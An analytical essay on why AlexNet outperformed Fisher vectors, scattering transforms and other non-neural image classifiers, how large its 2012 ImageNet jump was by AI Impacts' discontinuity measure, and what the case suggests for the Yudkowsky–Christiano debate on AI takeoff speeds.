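Adding cropped and mirrored pictures therefore explains none of the network's lead in this test. Mirror images alone barely changed either score, so nearly all of the benefit came from the crops.

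Colour explains a little more of the networks' lead. The networks used colour, while the Fisher vectors in the table used SIFT, which describes only brightness. Adding colour features to the Fisher vectors made no real difference once there were ten versions of each picture. When Chatfield and colleagues retrained a network on black-and-white pictures, it scored 77.0%, still nine points ahead of the Fisher vectors.

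Careful engineering improved the rival method more than either of these did. The same group's earlier Fisher vector system had scored 61.7%. They raised this to 68.0% by measuring patches at more sizes, rescaling the numbers differently, doubling the number of bell curves and using varied pictures. The group's network most like AlexNet scored 77.4%, so these changes closed about two fifths of the original gap. Fisher vectors had clearly not reached their limit in 2012, but their best version was still more than nine points behind.

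A further test combined the two sets of features to see whether the Fisher vectors contained anything the network lacked. The medium-sized network, in a version with a shorter list of features, improved only from 80.10% to 80.14%, so it had apparently already learned nearly everything useful that the Fisher vectors measured. In speech, by contrast, combining old and new systems had helped noticeably because they made different mistakes.

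One large weakness of the comparison is that the networks had already trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, while the Fisher vector system had seen only the 5,011 training photographs of PASCAL VOC. The comparison shows how much of the gap came from varied pictures, but not how much of the rest came from the network and how much from its extra training data.

*HEp-2 Cell Image Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) compares a network with two older methods, Fisher vectors and visual words, on one collection of microscope pictures of human cells. It reports that adding rotated copies of the training pictures raised the older methods' accuracy by about four points. The network overtook them only when it was also trained on rotated copies. The paper concludes that a large network is harder to train than hand-designed systems when examples are scarce. So varied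 pictures can decide which method wins on a small collection, even though they hardly affected the gap for a network that had already learned from a million photographs.

### Why labelled photographs helped the network more

AlexNet didn't win by having more weights. A Fisher vector system that describes each photograph with 32,768 numbers and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories has about 33 million weights in its classifiers. With the longest vectors, it has over 500 million, more than eight times as many as AlexNet.

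In the program that uses SIFT, a label such as "Irish terrier" affects only the last step, where the classifier decides how much weight to give each number. SIFT itself is a fixed formula, and the program fits its bell curves to patches without using the labels. If none of the numbers responds to the features that separate two breeds of terrier, another thousand labelled photographs won't create one that does. In AlexNet, every labelled photograph slightly adjusts every layer, so the network can develop a new feature when the existing ones confuse two breeds.

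LeCun's 1998 formula covers only the gap between training error and test error, and more examples narrow that gap for any learning method. More examples don't lower the training error of a linear classifier with unsuitable features. Once the gap is small, a method with fixed features gains little from more data, while a network can still use the extra data to learn more features.

Results on Caltech-101 fit this explanation. In 2009, with about 30 training pictures per category, convolutional networks got about 65% right, against 73% for SIFT features. In 2014, Chatfield and colleagues used the same number of Caltech-101 pictures per category, but their networks had first learned features from ImageNet, and the best one got 88% right. The 2014 networks were also larger and better designed, so the gain didn't come from the ImageNet photographs alone.

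In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) tested a rival to neural networks that has no learned features on both small and large collections of pictures. Their program takes random patches from the training pictures and records which of them most resemble each part of a new picture. A linear classifier then uses these records to choose a label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, the program got 86.9% right and AlexNet got 89.1%. The best kernel methods they list did slightly better than AlexNet, at 89.8%. But on ImageNet, the patch program had the right label among its five guesses for only 57.6% of photographs, more than 20 points behind AlexNet.

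Fixed features can therefore be nearly good enough for ten categories but far too weak for a thousand. Thiry and colleagues had limited computing power, so they shrank the ImageNet photographs and used only 2,048 patches. A larger version would probably do better, since doubling the width and height of the photographs raised the score by three points.

Some results don't show a lead that grows with data. AlexNet made about a third fewer top-5 errors than its rival both with 1,000 categories and with 10,184, although the larger collection had about four and a half million training photographs and the smaller one about 1.2 million. The larger collection also had fewer photographs per category, roughly 440 instead of 1,200, and AlexNet was compared with a different method in each test, so the two tests don't settle whether more data widened the lead.

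A better test would be to train a Fisher vector system and a network on a hundredth, a tenth and all of the ImageNet photographs, tuning both with equal care. If the two error rates fell in parallel, the network's advantage would not depend on the amount of data. If Fisher vectors improved faster, a larger collection might have let them catch up. If the explanation given here is right, Fisher vectors would lead on the smallest set and level off first.

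Fisher vectors also required a lot of computation, but slow computers did not hold them back. With ten versions of each picture, Chatfield and colleagues needed about 120 seconds on one processor core to compute the Fisher vectors for a photograph, but 2.4 seconds to compute the network's features. Training a network takes a lot of computation, but using it afterwards takes fairly little. At 120 seconds per photograph, the Fisher vectors for ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would take a single core more than four and a half years, though a well-equipped laboratory could easily divide the work among many machines. Faster computers would also have allowed longer vectors, but doubling the number of bell curves added only one point on PASCAL VOC.

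### Later attempts to match AlexNet

The obvious way to make Fisher vectors competitive again was to stack them in layers. In *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* (2013), Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman of the Oxford group computed Fisher vectors for many small regions of a photograph instead of one for the whole. They compressed these with weights learned from the labels, then treated the results as new patches and computed a second layer of Fisher vectors. This method was clearly more accurate than ordinary Fisher vectors and took less computation to train than a convolutional network, but it was still less accurate than AlexNet.

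The 2013 challenge results give little evidence that the older methods were catching up. Two of the weaker entries had top-5 errors of 24.4% and 25.2%. Even if both used refined versions of the older methods, the better one improved on the 2012 runner-up by less than two percentage points, while AlexNet had beaten that runner-up by nearly ten.

Another group of researchers started from the *scattering transform*, which resembles a convolutional network except that mathematicians choose its filters instead of training them. The filters are small wave patterns at several sizes and angles. The program applies them to the picture, discards the sign of the results, applies further filters and averages over small areas. By design, shifting or slightly bending the picture barely changes the output. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) reported accuracy comparable to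 that of features learned without labels, but networks trained with labels were already more accurate.

*Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) measured how much learning must be added to this transform to match AlexNet. The table combines the paper's figures with those for the patch method and the 2012 runner-up. All error rates are for photographs from the 2012 edition of ImageNet.

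| System | Year | Parts trained with labels | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | 2019 | Linear classifier | 55.3% |
| Random patches | 2021 | Linear classifier | 42.4% |
| Scattering | 2019 | Final layers like AlexNet's | 34.7% |
| Scattering | 2019 | Dictionary and linear classifier | 26.3% |
| Fisher vectors, contest runner-up | 2012 | Linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| Fisher vectors | 2015 | Final layers like AlexNet's | 21.6% |
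| AlexNet, standard copy | 2012 design | Every layer | 20.9% |
| Scattering | 2019 | Dictionary and final layers like AlexNet's | 19.0% |

The copy of AlexNet is slightly weaker than the original single network, which had an error of 18.2%, so the best scattering system roughly equalled the original. Zarka and colleagues take the 2015 Fisher vector result from Florent Perronnin, who helped develop the method, and Diane Larlus. That result suggests that Fisher vectors needed only a few learned layers on top to come within a percentage point of the copy's error.

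A similar hybrid had matched AlexNet's accuracy two years earlier. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) added three learned layers that each cover only a small area of the picture to hand-designed filters, followed by final layers that combine the whole picture. A later version of the paper, *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), gives this hybrid a top-1 error of 43.0%, against 43.1% for a copy of AlexNet. Hand-designed filters can therefore replace AlexNet's learned first layers with about the same accuracy, which somewhat undercuts the claim that the older methods' weakness was hand-engineering itself.

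These successes came five to seven years after AlexNet and used methods that nobody had in 2012, including *batch normalisation*, a 2015 technique that keeps each layer's outputs in a convenient range. Neural networks had also improved by then. Zarka and colleagues list a 152-layer network with a top-5 error of 5.9%, less than a third of their own system's.

### When a rival becomes a neural network

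The dictionary in the best scattering system shows how blurred the boundary is. The idea comes from *sparse coding*, a statistical technique that describes a list of measurements $\beta$ as a mixture of a few standard patterns. The patterns are the columns of a table $D$, and the program looks for a list of amounts $\alpha$, most of them zero, for which $D\alpha$ is close to $\beta$. It starts with $\alpha_0=0$ and repeats the step

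$$\alpha_n=\max\!\big(0,\;\alpha_{n-1}+D^{\top}(\beta-D\alpha_{n-1})-\lambda_n\big),$$

where $\lambda_n$ is a threshold that becomes smaller at each step. About 4% of the amounts end up above zero, and the program discards nearly half of the original signal's energy, most of which seems to be clutter that doesn't help to tell the categories apart.

Each step computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero, as a layer of rectified linear units does. Zarka and colleagues use twelve steps and learn $D$ from the labels by gradient descent through all of them. They call the result a deep convolutional network. Its advantage over AlexNet is that mathematicians can say what each part computes. When they let the program learn a second table in place of $D^{\top}$, the error fell further, to 16.3%, but the steps no longer produced a true sparse code and the network lost that advantage.

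Whether any rival caught up with AlexNet depends on whether such a system counts as one. One could argue that it does, because it grew out of signal processing, people designed its first stage, and it has far fewer kinds of parts that need training. In that case, the older tradition did eventually catch up. But a unit that adds up weighted inputs and learns its weights by gradient descent is a neural network unit under any ordinary definition, whatever tradition its designer comes from. If the system is excluded for that reason, no alternative in the table comes within five points of AlexNet.

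*Scalable Kernel Methods via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2014) describes a kernel classifier that nearly matched a neural network on ImageNet, but its input was 9,216 features from the last pooling layer of that same trained network. The experiment shows that the final layers of a network are replaceable, but it doesn't show that kernels could have won without a network to supply the features.

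On both readings, the gap came mainly from training several layers on the labels. Systems that did this reached AlexNet's level, whether those layers took pixels, wave patterns or Fisher vectors as input. Systems whose features were made without using the labels stayed well behind. A Fisher vector team that kept going after 2012 could probably have caught AlexNet within a few years by doing the same.

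### How fast networks improved after 2012

A rival would have had to catch a moving target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast it moved by fitting a formula to ImageNet results from over a hundred models. In simplified form, the formula is

$$1-P \;\approx\; \frac{A}{C^{0.154}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.063}},$$

where $P$ is the share of photographs that a network labels correctly with one guess, $C$ is the computation used in training and $D$ is the number of training pictures. Doubling the computation reduces the first term by about 10%, and doubling the pictures reduces the second by about 4%. Better methods make $A$ and $B$ smaller over time, and the data suggest that they mostly reduced $A$.

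On this estimate, improved methods halved the computation needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, though the figure could be anywhere from 4 to 25 months. An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown looked only at AlexNet's level of accuracy and found a halving time of 16 months. By 2019, a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation. The scattering systems that matched AlexNet at about that time had therefore reached a standard that other networks could meet with little computation.

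Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 network trained on the same photographs, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 65% of the improvement to better methods and 35% to more computation. Between AlexNet and the largest network in their comparison, they attribute 42% to methods, 44% to computation and 15% to data.

Such percentages depend on a convention for dividing credit. Suppose that a better method alone would raise accuracy from 50% to 55%, faster chips alone would raise it to 52%, and the two together would raise it to 70%. The method gets credit for 5 points if we count it first and 18 if we count it second. Erdil and Besiroglu average over all possible orders, which here gives 11.5 points to the method and 8.5 to the chips. But 13 of the 20 points appear only when both are present. Much of AlexNet's lead over Fisher vectors probably also required both, but nobody can calculate how much because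 all of Erdil and Besiroglu's comparisons start with AlexNet or a later network.

### Gains that appear only at a large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found direct evidence that the value of a method can depend on how much computation it gets. They compared the LSTM, a standard neural network design for predicting text before 2017, with the Transformer, which has since replaced it in nearly all language models. They trained small versions of both, with up to 29 million weights, and measured how much less computation the Transformer needed to reach the same accuracy. It needed about 8 times less at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less at a higher level.

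If the trend is extended to the computing budgets of 2023, it implies that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350. That figure is an extrapolation far beyond the networks the researchers trained, and their findings concern language. Most of the other improvements they tested reduced computation less than twofold, and the reduction seemed to stay about the same at every size. The researchers also warn that the field has spent years learning how to enlarge Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Vision researchers similarly neglected Fisher vectors after 2012.

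If vision works similarly, the 2009 Caltech-101 result and the 2012 ImageNet result are compatible. A researcher who compared a network with SIFT on 3,000 photographs would have seen the network lose, and could not have known that it would win on a million. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods are hard to recognise in advance, because their advantage at a small scale may be slight or even negative. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an example from vision in which Karpathy tried a miniature image-recognising Transformer with the same amount of computation as LeCun's 1989 network. It did badly, although large Transformers are among the most accurate networks on ImageNet.

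*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found. Perhaps good methods don't inherently need large scale, and researchers developed methods that suit large computers because computers were getting larger. The history of vision offers some support. For about a decade, vision researchers tested their features on collections of a few thousand photographs, so they kept and refined whatever worked at that size. Fisher vectors for a thousand categories were only a few years old when AlexNet beat them. With a million labelled photographs in 2002, researchers might have spent ten years building a stronger rival, or turned to neural networks sooner.

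## The jump measured in years of earlier progress

AlexNet lowered the best top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge by 9.4 percentage points in one year. The research group AI Impacts estimates that this was three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, less than the ten years the group requires to call a discontinuity substantial. But the contest had run only twice before, and AlexNet was eight to thirteen years ahead under another reasonable choice of trend.

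### How to count the years

The rule comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Let $m_0$ be the first record in the trend, $m_1$ the last record before the advance and $m_2$ the advance itself, at times $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The advance came early by

$$J=\frac{m_2-m_1}{r}-(t_2-t_1),\qquad r=\frac{m_1-m_0}{t_1-t_0}.$$

Here $r$ is the average yearly progress up to the last record. The fraction gives the number of years the new progress would have taken at that rate, and the last term subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a measure had been rising by two a year and reached 600 five years ago, and a new development has now taken it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the development came 95 years early. Because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century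 and then makes up all the missing progress at once scores zero.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress moderate and one worth at least 100 years large. A jump also counts as *robust* if a researcher judges that it clearly broke with an established trend. A record far from a line through a few scattered points is less surprising than one far from a long, smooth curve.

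The researchers also choose the trend by judgement, normally a straight line or an exponential curve, and they start a new trend when progress has clearly sped up. These choices hardly matter for a long and regular series, but for ImageNet they can determine the result.

### Three answers from three error rates

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* takes the lowest error of each year and measures progress on three scales. The group publishes only the final figures, rounded to 3, 4 and 6 years, but the steps are easy to reconstruct:

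| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | First year's progress | Second year's progress | Second divided by first | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percent | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of 1/error | 1.83 | 1.95 | 2.61 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1/error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

On the first scale, every percentage point counts the same. AI Impacts considers this the least plausible of the three, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. On the logarithmic scale, every halving of the error counts the same. The reciprocal, 1/error, is the average number of photographs per mistake, which rose from 3.5 to 3.9 and then to 6.1. Each percentage point counts for more on these two scales when the error is lower, so AlexNet's gain is larger on them.

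A worse problem with the raw scale here is that no result in 2012 could have passed the ten-year mark. At 2.4 points a year, the error would have reached zero less than eleven years after 2011, so even a perfect program in 2012 would have come only 9.75 years early. To pass the mark, AlexNet would have needed an error of 9.7% on the logarithmic scale or 13.3% on the reciprocal scale. The 2013 winner, with an error of 11.7%, would have passed on the reciprocal scale if it had appeared a year earlier.

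Three points are too few to show which scale gives the straightest line, and the best scale differs between other datasets. On the MNIST digits, the best non-neural method made 110 mistakes in 1995, 80 in 1998 and 56 in 2002. The count fell by 10 a year and then by 6, but the percentage fall was steadier, at about 10% a year and then 8.5%, which favours the logarithm over the raw count. On ImageNet after 2012, the winning error fell by 4.7 percentage points and then by 5.0, which is steadier on the raw scale than on either of the others.

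### Other ways to draw the trend

Only the first row of the next table comes from AI Impacts. The other rows are new calculations that apply its rule to other error rates, rounded to whole years.

| Trend before AlexNet | AlexNet's error | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners, 2010–2011 | 16.4% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| The same, with AlexNet's extra training data | 15.3% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
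| Best results on the 2010 photographs, five guesses | 17.0% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Best results on the 2010 photographs, one guess | 37.5% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Xerox's Fisher vectors, 2010–2011 | 16.4% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best non-neural record, 2010–2012 | 16.4% | 8 | 10 | 13 |

AlexNet's extra training data add about a year at most. A more serious objection is that the contest's test changed every year. The two rows for the 2010 photographs avoid this problem, because *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives three successive results on the same pictures: the 2010 winner, the Fisher vectors of 2011 and AlexNet. The jump is again well under ten years. Measured in years, it is larger with one guess than with five, even though AlexNet removed a smaller share of the mistakes with one guess, because earlier progress had been slower with one guess, at 1.4 points in a year (from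 47.1% to 45.7%).

Measured against Xerox's own rate of improvement, AlexNet was barely ahead of the trend. Xerox cut its error by 7.8 points in a year, from 33.6% in the first contest to 25.8% in the second. That rate is a poor guide to how fast the record was falling, because Xerox was partly catching up with the 2010 winner. But it does show how fast one team could still improve without a neural network, as does Tokyo's error, which fell by 9.8 points in 2012, slightly more than AlexNet cut from the record.

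The last row instead measures how far AlexNet was ahead of the other methods of 2012. The non-neural record was 25.8% in 2011 and did not improve in 2012, when the best non-neural entry had 26.2%. The record had therefore fallen by 2.4 points in two years, or 1.2 a year. AlexNet was 9.4 points below it, which is 7.8 years of progress at that rate. No elapsed time needs to be subtracted, because the comparison is within 2012. The same calculation gives 10.2 years on the logarithmic scale and 13.5 on the reciprocal scale, so AlexNet becomes a moderate discontinuity on the two scales that AI Impacts finds more plausible.

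That standstill may only reflect harder categories in 2012. If they alone explain why Xerox's error rose by 1.3 points that year, Tokyo's entry would have had an error of about 24.9% on the 2011 categories, a new record. Correcting both Tokyo's and AlexNet's errors for the harder categories gives estimates of 6, 8 and 11 years of earlier progress.

Whether AlexNet's jump exceeds ten years of earlier progress therefore depends on which trend is used. The AI Impacts trend uses only what an observer could have known before the 2012 contest, which is the natural way to define a surprise. The non-neural trend is better suited to comparing AlexNet with the best alternative, but it gives a lot of weight to one year without progress. The jump is not close to a large discontinuity on either trend. It would equal a century of progress on the raw scale only if the error had previously fallen by less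 than a tenth of a point a year.

### Why two contests make a weak trend

The AI Impacts rule requires at least two earlier records, and ImageNet had exactly two. All the figures based on contest winners therefore depend on the 2.4-point difference between those two records. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one point higher, at 26.8%, the three estimates would be 6, 9 and 12 years. If it had been one point lower, at 24.8%, they would be between 1.5 and 3 years.

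It is quite possible that the 2.4-point difference is off by one point, because the categories changed between contests. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, removing some that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the number of categories stayed the same and the number of photographs stayed roughly the same. That seems reasonable for a fall from 28.2% to 6.7% over five contests, but much less so for a difference of 2.4 points.

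Eleven teams took part in 2010 but only four in 2011, and the 2010 winner did not return. With more competition, the 2011 error might have been lower, the trend steeper and AlexNet's jump smaller. But progress is probably easiest in the first two years of a new contest, as teams learn to run familiar methods on far more photographs. If progress with the old methods was about to slow, the 2.4-point improvement overstates their long-run rate, and the estimate of three to six years is too low.

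Charts of the same period can make the gain look much larger than the years-early figure does. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short blog post, describes one or two entries in 2012 as far above the "ceiling implied by the traditional techniques". Such a chart compares AlexNet with the tightly bunched entries below it, a spread that the years-early figure doesn't account for. If the older methods had reached a ceiling, their rate of progress would be zero and AlexNet would be infinitely many years ahead, so the disagreement is partly about whether those methods were still improving.

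### Longer series

On the MNIST digits, the record fell from 70 mistakes in 1995 to 56 in 2002, or two a year. Simard's 2003 network made 40. By the same rule, it came 7 years early if progress is measured by the number of mistakes, 10 by the logarithm of that number and 13 by its reciprocal. All three figures are higher than the published estimates for AlexNet. That is surprising for a result that few people outside the field have heard of, and chance could explain part of the 16-mistake difference.

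However, the 1995 record belonged to a neural network. The non-neural methods alone progressed faster, from 110 mistakes to 56 over the same seven years. Measured against that rate, Simard's network was only 1, 2 and 5 years early.

The digit results also show that neglect of rival methods can make a gradual lead look like a jump of decades. By 2012 the best non-neural method made 52 mistakes, only four fewer than ten years before, and the best networks made 23. At the average rate of non-neural progress since 1995, the networks were 9 years ahead when progress is measured by the raw number of mistakes, 19 by its logarithm and 41 by its reciprocal. But the networks had improved gradually, taking nine years to get from 40 mistakes to 23. The ImageNet figures of 8, 10 and 13 years may be inflated in the same way.

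The PASCAL VOC contest gives a rough check for finding objects in photographs. *Low-Power Computer Vision* (2019) reports that the best average precision in detection rose from 0.28 to 0.41 before the contest ended in 2012. It misprints the period as "2009 - 2005", which probably means 2009 to 2012, because the 2005 contest had only four categories and would not be comparable. About a year after the contest ended, R-CNN, the detector built on AlexNet's design, reached 0.537 on the 2010 edition. If the earlier rise took three years, R-CNN reached its score about 2 years sooner than the earlier pace would predict. That lead becomes 3 years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error (the shortfall from a perfect score), and 4 years if it is measured by the error's reciprocal. If the rise took the full seven years from 2005, the three leads are 6, 8 and just under 10 years.

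Those PASCAL scores are also evidence that vision was improving before 2012. Object detection rose from 0.28 to 0.41, although Entropic Thoughts describes "years of nothing" in that task before neural networks. In the contest's classification task, average precision rose from 0.65 to 0.82 over the same period, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score by about half.

The other two tests support weaker conclusions. On the small Caltech-101 collection, the 2009 network did worse than the best hand-designed features, so there was no jump to measure. For the Switchboard telephone recordings, we can at least calculate how slowly the older methods must have been improving for the jump to equal ten years of progress. On the second test set, the 2011 deep network made 6% fewer errors than the best Gaussian system, which was trained on far more data. That lead equals ten years of progress only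 if the older methods had been removing about 0.6% of their errors a year, which would be extremely slow. The network made 32% fewer errors than the Gaussian system trained on the same data. For that lead to equal ten years, the older methods would have had to be removing less than about 4% of their errors a year.

### A change in the rate

AlexNet's 2012 result looks less like an isolated leap when compared with the years that followed. The winning ImageNet error fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, so the largest fall came two years after AlexNet. On the logarithmic scale, yearly progress in the 2012 to 2014 contests was five times as fast as it had been from 2010 to 2011, though part of the increase must have come from the many teams that joined.

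Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that sudden jumps and lasting changes in the speed of progress often occur together. Of the 38 trends that she and her colleagues at AI Impacts studied, 15 had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. She also describes how the speed can change without any single great advance. A new kind of technology may improve quickly for years without affecting the overall record, because it is still worse than the old one. When it overtakes the old technology, the record starts to follow the new, steeper line. Aircraft overtook ocean liners in this way, except that they first had to be able to fly 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then they were about four times as fast.

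The results in vision fit fairly well with neural networks having been tried soon after they could beat other methods. They were behind on Caltech-101 in 2009, but ahead on traffic signs in 2011 and on ImageNet in 2012. However, nobody entered a deep network in the first two ImageNet contests, so we can't tell how much of AlexNet's lead would have shown up in them.

### AlexNet among other technologies

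The 38 trends range from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. AI Impacts found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them and of at least a hundred years in 15. The group looked for cases that people already suspected of being sudden, so these shares would be far too high for technology in general. It calls its results a "loose upper bound". Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

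The largest of these jumps were much bigger than AlexNet's. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons had some 4,500 times the power of TNT, a jump equal to around 7,000 years of earlier progress and out of the ordinary on any scale.

The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, is a better parallel for how the size of a jump depends on the growth curve assumed. It was around 400 years ahead if ship size was expected to grow linearly or exponentially. But the warships that AI Impacts used as a guide had been growing along an even steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

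The frequency of jumps also seems to depend on what is measured. Sixteen of the trends track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six track how well a product does its main job, and only two of those had any jump of ten years or more. The error rate of a recognition program arguably belongs in the second group, where sudden advances were less common even though the cases were picked because they were suspected of having them.

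An advance can be important without showing up as a jump. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. According to Grace, it was not much more effective than the previous drug but was far less unpleasant to take. She also lists AlexNet as important progress that was "only a few years ahead" of a very short trend.

Chess is the only other case in the survey that concerns AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. A four-year jump in 2008 stands out because the rest of the series is regular. AlexNet's jump on the logarithmic scale was also about four years, but it was measured against only two earlier ImageNet contests, while the chess jump was measured against more than twenty years of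 ratings.

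## What the case shows about sudden progress in AI

AlexNet's jump probably equaled only a few years of earlier progress, which fits the view that AI improves gradually. But nobody could have predicted the jump from the earlier contest results, and that fits the view that AI improves suddenly.

The two views concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. If AI's abilities grow gradually, governments and companies will see weaker systems first and can learn from those systems' failures, but if the abilities jump, there may be almost no warning.

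Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the best-known debate on this question and lists each side's favourite examples. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks gradual change is more likely, cites chess programs, ships, computers and the Industrial Revolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could become dangerous very suddenly, prefers nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at Go. Neither list includes image recognition, but the two men's general claims suggest how AlexNet's arrival should have looked.

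### Does a weaker version come first?

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, predicted that the world economy will double in size over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now takes about 25 years to double, so even this "slow" scenario would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. His argument, including what he added in a later written conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), goes roughly like this:

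1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse one will already be very useful, so it will change the world before the better one arrives.
3. Where many people compete to improve something valuable, they have already taken the easy gains, so big jumps are rare.
4. People will be spending enormous sums on AI by then, so it will be that kind of field.

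The history of computer vision supports the claim that a method appears in a worse form before it produces a large gain. Convolutional networks had been recognizing digits since 1989, so anyone who read the papers could have followed the method for two decades before AlexNet.

The case gives less support to the claim that the worse version is already very useful. In 2009, convolutional networks still did worse than SIFT features on Caltech-101, so people who wanted to sort photographs had no reason to use them. Three years later, AlexNet beat every other method on ImageNet. A method can improve steadily for years and still be of very little use until it overtakes the one people already have.

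Yudkowsky objects to *Takeoff speeds* on much the same grounds. He argues that an earlier system can contain 95% of a later system's technology but have less than 10% of its effect on the world. AlphaGo is one of his examples. Very little in it was new to AI, and its ingredients included rectified linear units and the multiplication of large matrices, but it broke the trend in Go-playing strength.

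However, if people try the new method around the time it overtakes the old one, they gain only the small difference between the two. Christiano accepts that a new method that improves faster than its rivals can bring "giant wins". He says the size of the win depends on whether people try the method when it is still slightly worse than the old one or only when it is far better, and he bets that they will try it early.

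That bet would have won in speech recognition, where researchers tried neural networks in full recognisers from the early 1990s and the lead in 2009 was slight. But it would have lost in the ImageNet challenge, where no deep network competed before AlexNet. A deep network entered in 2011 might have split AlexNet's lead into two smaller steps.

### How crowded was computer vision?

Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory taking up Go, when one of the leading earlier programs, Zen, had been mostly the work of a single programmer. He expects fewer such jumps as investment grows, and he thinks even AlphaGo's was "more like a few years" of progress. He told Yudkowsky that "you don't really understand what happened with deep learning in board games", but admitted that he did not know in much detail either.

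More money does not explain AlexNet. Three people built it and trained it on two graphics cards, and they beat established laboratories.

The field was crowded in the sense that many laboratories worked on recognising objects in photographs, mostly with hand-designed features. But only six teams entered the ImageNet challenge in 2012, and even fewer groups worked on deep networks for images. LeCun's and Schmidhuber's groups had produced the leading deep-network results of the previous few years, and Hinton's group produced AlexNet.

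Many people were trying to reduce the error rate, but most of them were trying to do it with hand-designed features. Conference reviewers gave them a reason to continue by marking LeCun's paper down for having none. Christiano's argument works best when competitors try every promising approach, and they may not do so even in a crowded field.

The ImageNet case also bears on Yudkowsky's favourite example, the evolution of humans from apes much like chimpanzees. The change in the brain was small by evolutionary standards, but it led to science and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to do science, so an easy improvement could go unused for a very long time, whereas engineers work directly on what they want. Vision researchers were working directly on ImageNet's error rate, and they still missed a gain of over nine points that a newcomer found.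 But they missed it for only two or three years, so the case counts only slightly against Christiano's argument.

Yudkowsky suggested a different comparison, with an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about a technique such as batch normalisation. Christiano answered that this happens all the time to individual projects, but not to the best systems in a field. AlexNet is a partial exception, because similar techniques, such as dropout and rectified linear units, helped it set a new record, but it used a different method from the previous record-holders.

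### A smooth line drawn afterwards

Yudkowsky also doubts that smooth trends are much use for prediction. He expects that even if AI ends the world abruptly, somebody could look back and find "smooth trendlines underneath". He says that to make predictions from such a trendline, we would need to know which point on it corresponds to which ability, and we could know that only if we had watched the same history on other planets.

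The ImageNet results illustrate his point. The table compares the winning top-5 error with two straight lines, one based only on the 2010 and 2011 results and the other joining the 2010 and 2014 results.

| Contest | Winning error | Line drawn in 2011 | Line drawn in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 23.4% | 17.5% |
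| 2013 | 11.7% | 21.0% | 12.1% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 18.6% | 6.7% |

Looking back from 2014, AlexNet is only about one point better than a steady trend, and the odd result is the disappointing one of 2011. A forecaster in 2011 would have expected an error of 23.4% the next year and been wrong by seven points. The measure is the same in both cases, so the smooth line of 2014 is no evidence that anyone could have seen AlexNet coming. (It is also easy to fit a line to five points when two of them fix its ends.)

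Christiano called Yudkowsky's objection "totally bogus". He offered to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark in use, and told Yudkowsky to name a better measure if he thought these were the wrong ones. That demand is reasonable. ImageNet's top-5 error was a benchmark in use before 2012, and the forecast based on it was off by about three years' worth of progress, so anyone who had allowed for an error of that size would have been prepared for the result.

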